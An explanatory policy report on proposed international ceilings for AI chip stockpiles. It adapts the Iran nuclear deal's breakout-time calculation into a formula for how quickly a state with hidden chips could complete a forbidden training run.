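# Breakout time and hidden reserves under limits on AI chip stockpiles

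## What a ceiling on AI chips limits, and how it could be passed

A ceiling on AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. States would agree to limit how much AI computing hardware each of them, or each company under its jurisdiction, may hold. They would also report their chips and allow them to be monitored. No binding ceiling exists as of December 2026. The proposals come mostly from researchers who expect advanced AI to be dangerous. These researchers regard chips as the ingredient of AI that inspectors could count most easily, because chips are expensive, specialised and needed by the thousand.

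The usefulness of a ceiling on AI chips depends on how long a violator would need to exceed it. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for the time between deciding to violate an agreement and gaining the forbidden capability. The concept was central to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. For AI, the forbidden capability would be a training run of a certain size, and the question is how quickly and secretly a state could assemble the hardware for it.

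### Chips, operations and training runs

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and other firms first developed for video games. They suit AI because graphics and AI both involve applying the same simple operation to many numbers at once. A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers run text and other data through the model in batches and correct the weights slightly after each one.

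Each multiplication or addition during training is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. Leading models of 2023 and early 2024, such as GPT-4, took on the order of 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Chips differ in speed, so a limit on the number of chips alone would mean little. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second, the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers. By the conversion that CSIS uses, Nvidia's later B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents and the GB300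 as about 3.8.

No chip runs at its peak for long, because it has to wait for data from its own memory and results from other chips. The share of peak performance that a training run achieves is called its utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent when they estimate training costs. At that rate, a single H100 would need 64 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the GPT-4 scale, while a thousand of them would need a little over three weeks. This is why developers wire thousands of chips together in one data centre.

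The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic and ignores its memory. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that a chip that moves data to and from memory faster can train larger models and wastes less of its computing power. Scher and colleagues accept that memory matters, but judge it less important than arithmetic speed.

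### Two reasons to want a ceiling

One reason for a ceiling on AI chips is safety. If training above a certain size might produce a system that nobody can control, the ceiling should keep everyone below that size. The other reason is to maintain a balance between two rivals, each of which wants assurance that the other will not pull far enough ahead to dominate it. A single agreement could serve both aims, but they lead to different answers on almost every practical question.

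A hidden reserve is a stock of chips that a party holds but has not declared. If the aim is safety, the reserve's absolute size matters, because twenty thousand secret chips can perform the same dangerous training run whether the rest of the world owns one million chips or a hundred million. Scher and colleagues make this point against the view that new production will soon make any old stock that inspectors missed insignificant. For a party that cares about balance, the same twenty thousand chips give an advantage of only 2 per cent against a rival's million, which is hardly worth the risk of discovery.

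A safety agreement also needs more members than a balance agreement, because it has to cover every country able to train a dangerous system, not only the rivals. Scher and colleagues expect that a US-Chinese halt without global enforcement would hold only until the next-closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

Better algorithms also affect the two kinds of ceiling differently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A safety ceiling would therefore have to be lowered over time. A balance between rivals would survive if both had access to the same methods, but a discovery that one side kept secret could upset it.

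A ceiling that holds everyone at their current number of chips may be good for safety, but it also preserves the leader's advantage, which makes it harder to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

### Limits that governments have tried

The closest thing to a national chip ceiling so far was the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. Eighteen close allies could buy without limit, while China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Every other country had a cap. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives the default cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length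 of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840, so the cap allowed each country a total of just under 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027.

The cap had several exceptions. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government that signed a security arrangement with the United States could double its allocation, and a company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs did not count toward the cap.

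CSIS describes the purpose as keeping the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule placed at 10^26 FLOP. This was a lopsided form of the balance aim, since it preserved a lead. At 50 per cent utilisation, a country that put its whole allocation into one data centre would have reached 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks, so the cap could keep a country below that threshold only if its chips stayed scattered among hospitals, ministries and businesses.

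CSIS also calculated that the cap would allow 50,000 H100s, about 22,000 B200s, or about 13,200 GB300s, all of which provide the same computing power. Because that total stays fixed as chips improve, capped countries would fall further behind buyers who face no cap.

The framework never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries in the second tier. Even in full effect, the rule would have been a limited test of ceilings, because the capped countries had not agreed to it and it counted licensed sales. Chips that a country made itself or bought from smugglers would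 not have counted toward its cap.

A different kind of cap, set as a ratio, has applied to China since January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets American officials license sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, provided that shipments of each product there do not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The bureau says it intends to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, estimated that the rule would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s. Because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, this is about eighteen times the allocation that a middle-group country would have had under the withdrawn framework. China has used little of this allowance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI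 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November 2026 of a "paucity of orders".

### Limits on paper

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their draft agreement of November 2025 is aimed mainly at safety. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

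To make these rules checkable, the draft would confine every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of H100s in 2025) to monitored facilities. A cluster means chips that are in one place, share fast network links or work together on a task. The draft therefore limits a party's unmonitored chips more than its total stock. Sixteen H100s at 50 per cent utilisation would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is slow enough to protect the ban. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so enforcing the approval rule for mid-sized runs would depend partly on trust.

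The ban is strict enough to have blocked the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, which took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

Other proposals set different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that four give a figure: the MIRI draft and three others from 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Two of the four would also ban clusters above a certain speed in FLOP per second, which can be converted directly into H100-equivalents.

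| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) |

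The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which greatly affects how much a hidden reserve can do. Ten thousand secret H100s at 50 per cent utilisation would break the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half days, but would need more than six years to break the limit of 10^27. A strict threshold keeps the world further from danger but makes cheating far easier, because a much smaller stock is enough. A loose threshold would offer less protection over time, because if algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, in a little over six years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 10^27 today.

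### Where diplomacy stands

Any serious ceiling would need the consent of the United States and China, which have begun to talk about AI but have not publicly discussed limits on chips. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a summit that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

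Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). They are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

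The United States has meanwhile tightened its policy on the chips themselves. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips through data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). That rule restricts only China's supply, whereas a ceiling would bind both countries, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist.

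### Four ways past a ceiling

A state could get past a ceiling on AI chips in four ways. It could keep a hidden reserve, either by leaving chips out of its first declaration or by smuggling them in later. It could make new chips at home, in a factory that inspectors do not know about or cannot enter. It could use hardware that the agreement does not count, such as the graphics cards in gaming computers, and train one model across many small sites. Or it could abandon secrecy, expel the inspectors and use its declared stock (the chips it had reported and opened to monitoring) for a forbidden training run.

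## How breakout time was calculated for Iran

American officials used "breakout" to mean Iran's open use of declared equipment. They defined Iran's breakout time as the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear weapon, working at full speed in facilities that inspectors already knew about. This figure shaped the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, five other powers and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

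### Enrichment and separative work

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope required for uranium-based nuclear weapons. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so engineers connect well over a hundred of them in a group called a cascade.

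Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of uranium and the degree of enrichment. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, gave figures for Iran's centrifuges in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from March 2015. The first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, performed between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. Its successor, the IR-2m, was rated at 5 SWU a year.

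The calculation also depends on how much uranium is assumed to be enough for one bomb. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in 27 or 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Experienced weapons states have managed with less, but a country building its first bomb would waste some material. Heinonen estimated that producing this quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

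Most of the enrichment work comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.5 per cent enrichment there are 28, and at 20 per cent there are four. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent therefore takes about 90 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, as the Arms Control Association explained in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). A country with a stock of partly enriched uranium can start a dash to a bomb with most of the enrichment work already done.

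### The calculation

In its simplest form, the estimate is one division:

breakout time in years = SWU still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* applied this to the 5,060 IR-1s that the deal allowed Iran to run. Production records from Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, implied an output of 0.79 SWU per machine per year, or just under 4,000 SWU a year for all 5,060. The Wisconsin Project assumed a bomb with a 16 kg core, the amount in an Iraqi design from the 1980s, and calculated that making the core from natural uranium would take about 4,000 SWU. Breakout would therefore take about a year.

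The result changes greatly if Iran starts with low-enriched uranium. With 1,053 kg of hexafluoride at 3.5 per cent, only 955 SWU of work would remain for the same bomb, and the 5,060 machines would finish it in less than three months. The Wisconsin Project's results for three sizes of plant show how much depends on the starting material:

| IR-1 centrifuges | From natural uranium | From ample low-enriched uranium |
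|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 6.8 months | 1.6 months |
| 6,104 (the most the deal let Iran keep installed) | 10 months | 2.4 months |
| 5,060 (the most it let Iran use for enrichment) | 12 months | 2.9 months |

Limiting only the centrifuges would have added little more than a month to Iran's breakout time, and removing only the uranium stock would have raised the estimate to about seven months. The negotiators needed both measures to reach a year. In November 2015 Iran had 8,306 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, enough for seven bombs by the Wisconsin Project's count. The deal cut this to 300 kg, less than a third of what one bomb requires.

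On the Wisconsin Project's assumptions, using even 300 kg would shorten breakout time from a year to a little over nine months. If the bomb needs the IAEA's larger quantity of uranium, and therefore 5,000 SWU, breakout with the same machines and the same 300 kg would take a little over twelve months. The official estimate of a year thus depended partly on how much uranium the analysts thought Iran's first bomb would contain.

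### Why negotiators wanted a year

Before an interim agreement froze parts of the programme in November 2013, estimates put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a bomb after further enrichment. American negotiators were instructed to raise breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade one limit against another, for instance by allowing a larger uranium stock in exchange for fewer centrifuges.

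The Belfer Center's *The Iran Nuclear Deal* sets out the final terms. For ten years, Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, all at Natanz. For fifteen years, it could hold no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, could not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, and could not enrich any at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain. Surplus centrifuges went into storage under IAEA monitoring.

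A one-year breakout time was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response", according to Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official whom the Congressional Research Service quotes. Heinonen divided breakout time into detection time and action time, and estimated detection time for two cases. If Iran did not try to hide its activity, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors would rely on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse. A second round of samples and Iran's explanations would take at least another month. Heinonen, whose own breakout estimates for the emerging deal were well under a year, thought this would leave only three or four months to act.

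Keeping breakout time at a year also required constant attention to Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told the US Senate in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* (Albright, 2015) that about 5,000 IR-1s would produce some 100 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride a month, so Iran would have to dilute it, export it or stop production to stay under the cap. A few hundred kilograms over the cap would shorten breakout time by several months, and more than about 1,200 kg would bring it below six months. Heinonen called such gradual excess "creep-out". He noted that Iran's stock had stayed above the agreed 7.5 tonnes in every IAEA report since the interim agreement of 2013.

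### Objections to the figure

After enriching enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape a core, build the explosive system around it and fit the weapon to a missile. According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies estimated in 2015 that these steps would take about a year, but that Iran could do most of the work while it was still enriching. On that view, the whole project would also take about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, cited by the Arms Control Association, estimated a bigger gap, with Iran six months from having enough uranium and two years from having a weapon. The association added that a state would be unlikely to risk war for a single untested device, and that building several bombs would take more uranium and more time.

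The argument for the narrower measure is that enrichment is the hardest step and the one that needs a large plant. Weapon design and metalwork can be done in small workshops, where inspectors would have little chance of measuring progress. Governments that waited for evidence of an assembled weapon might never get it. Because the aim was to leave time to intervene, it made sense to end the calculation at the last stage inspectors could observe.

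A more damaging objection is that Iran might use secret sites. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year estimate assumed Iran would use its declared facilities, although the US government had judged it more likely to use covert ones. Specialists call the covert path "sneak-out". Iran could build a complete secret supply chain, from uranium mine to centrifuge hall, or it could make low-enriched uranium at a known plant and move it to a small hidden one for the last stage. The second option worried Heinonen because Iran would already have done most of the enrichment work at the declared plant.

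The reply was that the deal addressed sneak-out by other means. Iran agreed to monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and of rotor tubes and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, for 20 years. A state that relied only on secret sites would also have to build up its capacity from a low base, which would take much longer than a breakout from declared ones. The monitoring made a secret programme harder, but the negotiators had no estimate of the time one would need, because nobody could calculate how long a plant of unknown size would take to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

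Albright found a gap in these provisions. Inspectors could count the rotor tubes that Iran declared, but the deal gave them no right to the records that would show how many Iran had made. He suggested comparing the declaration with Iran's past imports of special steel and carbon fibre. Iran was known to have roughly 1,200 IR-2m centrifuges, but some experts thought it might have made as many as 3,000. He also criticised the rule that allowed Iran up to 24 days before it had to admit inspectors to a suspect site. He judged that Iran could clear out a plant of a few hundred advanced centrifuges in that time, but not one with thousands.

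Even for the declared sites, experts who used similar methods reached different results. Albright's group estimated an average of 12 to 14 months for about 6,000 IR-1s and 300 kg of low-enriched material, which confirmed the official figure. But the surplus centrifuges were in storage, and a country breaking out would presumably reinstall them. If Iran reinstalled two cascades a month, starting with its IR-2ms, the estimate fell to six or seven months. If it could reinstall only IR-1s, the estimate was nine or ten months. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had told senators that reinstalling everything would take two to three years, but this implied much the same monthly pace. The disagreement was over whether Iran could start with its best machines and get them working quickly.

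Smaller assumptions, such as the output of each centrifuge, also changed the estimate. Shortly before the deal, Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1s would need about nine months from natural uranium, assuming each machine produced 1 SWU a year. With the Wisconsin Project's figure of 0.79 SWU, the same calculation gives nearly twelve months. Output was harder to estimate for Iran's newer centrifuges, because inspectors had not reported on them for more than a decade, as they had on the IR-1.

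The estimate also held for only a limited time. President Obama conceded in 2015 that advanced centrifuges would reduce breakout time "almost down to zero" by years 13 to 15 of the deal (*Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, Bipartisan Policy Center). Albright's institute first estimated six months for year 13, then lowered this to four months after seeing Iran's unpublished plan for its centrifuges (*Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan*, Institute for Science and International Security, 2016).

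Breakout time measures a state's capability, not its intentions. The Arms Control Association noted that Iran's estimated breakout time fell by more than half in 2019 and 2020, although the State Department saw no sign of work on a weapon. Iran announced its breaches in advance and said it would reverse them if sanctions ended. This is a good reason not to treat a short breakout time as proof of a plan to build a bomb. It is a weaker argument against limits, because a government can change its intentions much faster than it can build centrifuges.

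### From a year to less than a week

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. By June 2020 it had 1,088 kg of low-enriched uranium and several hundred advanced centrifuges, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. In February 2021 it ended the additional monitoring the deal had introduced.

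According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. The time was so short mainly because Iran had begun to stockpile uranium enriched to 20 and then 60 per cent. With further enrichment, its total stock would have been enough for more than a dozen weapons.

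By then a return to the old limits would not have restored the old breakout time, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges and no agreement could undo that. *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (Misztal and Ruhe, 2022), a paper from an advocacy group critical of the deal, estimated a breakout time of 4.8 to 6.5 months under a revived agreement in which Iran again put its surplus centrifuges into storage. State Department officials also expected less than a year.

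Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October 2025, ten years after its adoption. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium a month later, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume. A second American and Israeli offensive began in February 2026, but it focused on conventional forces.

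Public estimates since the June 2025 strikes have mostly concerned the time to a finished weapon. American intelligence agencies put this at nine months before the strikes and one year afterwards, and the 2026 war did not change their view, according to *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026). The strikes wrecked Iran's main enrichment plants and so added about three months to the estimate.

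### An estimate without an inventory

The IAEA's last figures for Iran's most sensitive material are 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20 per cent. The larger figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the agency cannot establish how much remains, in what form or where, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran's foreign minister has said the uranium is under the rubble, and the IAEA's chief believes it is still in the country. Some of it was in tunnels at Isfahan before the war, but inspectors have not been able to check whether it is still there.

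They know even less about one of the enrichment plants. Iran declared a new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. They inspected the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel, in September 2026. Iran says it cannot discuss further inspections while the United States is threatening to attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

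American and Iranian officials both say that Iran has not resumed enrichment. The IAEA could not confirm this in its February 2026 report, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The agency says it has lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it has gone so long without checking Iran's nuclear material that it has lost track of it.

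The breakout formula still works, but nobody outside Iran can be sure what numbers to put into it. Suppose Iran had a hidden hall with 1,000 working IR-2ms, each performing 4 SWU a year, the output that Albright assumed. Starting from natural uranium, the hall would need fifteen months to produce the IAEA's significant quantity. Starting from enough uranium enriched to 20 per cent, with nine-tenths of the work already done, it would need between six and seven weeks, and starting from 60 per cent would take even less time. If no centrifuges survived, or if the uranium cannot be recovered and Iran has to start again, breakout could take years. All of these cases are consistent with what inspectors have been able to verify since June 2025.

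In 2015 the experts' estimates of breakout time at Iran's declared sites ranged from about six to fourteen months. The experts could trace the differences to particular assumptions about centrifuges and bomb design because inspectors had counted the centrifuges at those sites and weighed the uranium. Without a reliable inventory, better modelling cannot narrow the range. A ceiling on AI chips would lack such an inventory from the first day if the parties left a large number of chips out of their opening declarations.

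## A breakout formula for chips

Other parties would want to know how long a party needs to complete the training run that its chip ceiling exists to prevent. The target compute is the size of that run in FLOP. The time it takes to exceed the ceiling matters little, because a party already at the ceiling breaks the agreement by hiding one more chip, which gives it no useful capability.

A violator has to assemble its chips into a working cluster and then carry out the run. Its breakout time, T, is the sum of the two:

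T = assembly time + F / (N × s × u)

F is the target compute, N the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and u the utilisation. The fraction has the same form as the calculation for Iran, with F replacing the separative work a bomb requires and N × s × u, the cluster's actual speed, replacing the centrifuges' yearly output. Assembly time corresponds to the months Albright allowed for Iran to reinstall its stored centrifuges.

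### A worked example

The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so this example uses that figure for s. For u, it uses 35 per cent instead of the 50 per cent that Scher and colleagues assume, because a secret cluster would probably run less efficiently than a leading company's. The lower figure makes every run 43 per cent longer. On these assumptions, one chip performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

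A reserve of 100,000 H100-equivalents would then reach 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days and 10^27 in about 331 days. A reserve of 10,000 would need 331 days to reach 10^26. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored in one cluster, would need between five and six years to reach 10^24.

The table adds an assumed 120 days of assembly in every case. Measured assembly times vary, and sixteen chips would take far less work to install than 100,000.

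| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Target compute | Training time | Breakout time | Assembly's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 33 days | 153 days | 78% |
| 100,000 | 10^27 FLOP | 331 days | 451 days | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 123 days | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 331 days | 451 days | 27% |
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 6 years | 5% |

For a target of 10^26, assembly and training take equally long with about 27,600 chips. Extra chips save much more time below that number than above it. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 chips shortens breakout by 165 days, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 shortens it by only 17. The total can't fall below the 120 days needed for assembly, however many chips are used. A state with a large reserve would therefore gain more by installing its chips in a hidden data centre in advance. With assembly already done, 100,000 chips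 would reach the target after 33 days of training.

The balance point is proportional to the target, at about 276,000 chips for 10^27 and 276 for 10^24. Under a limit as strict as MIRI's, any sizeable reserve would finish training so quickly that inspectors would have to notice the cluster while the violator was still building it.

The formula treats N as fixed, although a state with a secret factory could keep adding chips. It also allows training runs of any length, but developers rarely train for as long as 331 days. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs.

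### Chips behave more like centrifuges than uranium

In the formula, chips correspond to centrifuges, although writers on AI governance often compare them to enriched uranium because both are scarce materials that inspectors can count. A bomb uses up its uranium, so a state that wants a second bomb has to enrich another batch, whereas a cluster that finishes one training run can start another the next day. The 100,000 chips that needed 153 days for their first run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 33 for the second.

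Because chips are reusable, inspectors have to account for the chips' working time as well as their number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work at a declared data centre. The operator would keep a register of what its chips had done, inspectors would check it, and the operator would have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. With the values of s and u used here, 10^26 FLOP takes about 79 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so an operator that could disguise 9 per cent of its chips' work would have enough. It could spread that work over the year, because a training run can stop and resume from a saved copy.

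The closest equivalent of Iran's low-enriched uranium is a trained model, because a violator who starts with one can skip much of the work. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause*, an essay posted in September 2026, uses this parallel to propose limits based on how long a skilled violator would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. Negotiators could then trade one limit against another, as they did with Iran. For example, allowing a stronger model with a ceiling of N chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with a ceiling of 2N.

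A chip agreement could limit hardware, but unlike a limit on uranium, it could not reliably remove a state's head start. Iran could ship its surplus uranium abroad, and inspectors could weigh what was left. The essay proposes destroying the weights of the strongest existing models, but weights are files. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that those of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy even if it had.

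Another difference, according to the essay, is that a better model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriched uranium does nothing to speed up enrichment. This is right, although the last stretch of enrichment goes quickly too. The important difference is that an enrichment plant's output is predictable, while nobody knows how much a given model would speed up research.

Chips are also harder to detect than centrifuges. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that verifying nuclear and AI agreements involves similar problems, including equipment with civilian uses, sensitive information and inventories that inspectors can check. But centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles, which inspectors can collect and analyse, and AI chips leave no comparable trace. Chips are also ordinary commercial goods, which universities and companies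 buy by the thousand. Uranium enriched to 90 per cent at a secret site would be strong evidence of a weapons programme, whereas a room of undeclared chips might belong to a business that had failed to report them. Baker notes that one difference helps inspectors, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can supply a nuclear programme.

Unlike uranium, a stored chip loses relative value as newer ones appear. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that both the number of chips in the leading systems and the performance of each chip had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year since 2019, so total performance grew about 2.5 times a year. The largest system in March 2025 had 200,000 chips. If the trend continued, a hidden reserve half that size would have about 3 per cent of the leading system's computing power three years later. This would reassure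 only a party that worried about balance, and only if its own declared stock kept improving. Under a ceiling that froze everyone's computing power, the hidden chips would keep their relative value.

### A target that keeps falling

Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb requires, so experts' estimates of the enrichment work for a first Iranian bomb were fairly close together. No physical constant fixes F, and published proposals for it range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Any number negotiators chose would soon be out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

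Estimates of how quickly this happens vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family gives a factor of four and another gives twenty. The full range is from one, meaning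 no progress, to fifty.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research institute where Ho works, gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from two to fifty. This estimate includes the later stages of training, which most earlier estimates left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times, citing a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for models that match a level someone else has already reached.

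The next table applies several of these rates to a reserve of 10,000 chips and a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. It leaves out assembly.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Training time now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (the rate Scher and colleagues use) | 331 days | 110 days | 37 days |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 331 days | 55 days | 9 days |
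| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 331 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| 60 times (MIRI's highest) | 331 days | 6 days | 2 hours |

A hidden reserve can therefore become more dangerous while it sits in storage, even as it shrinks relative to the newest clusters. The effect matters even within a single breakout. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the target would fall by 45 per cent during 120 days of assembly. If the violator could use the new methods, its 10,000 chips would finish in about ten months instead of fifteen. After one year at that rate, sixteen chips would need about eleven months to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today, down from more than five and a half years.

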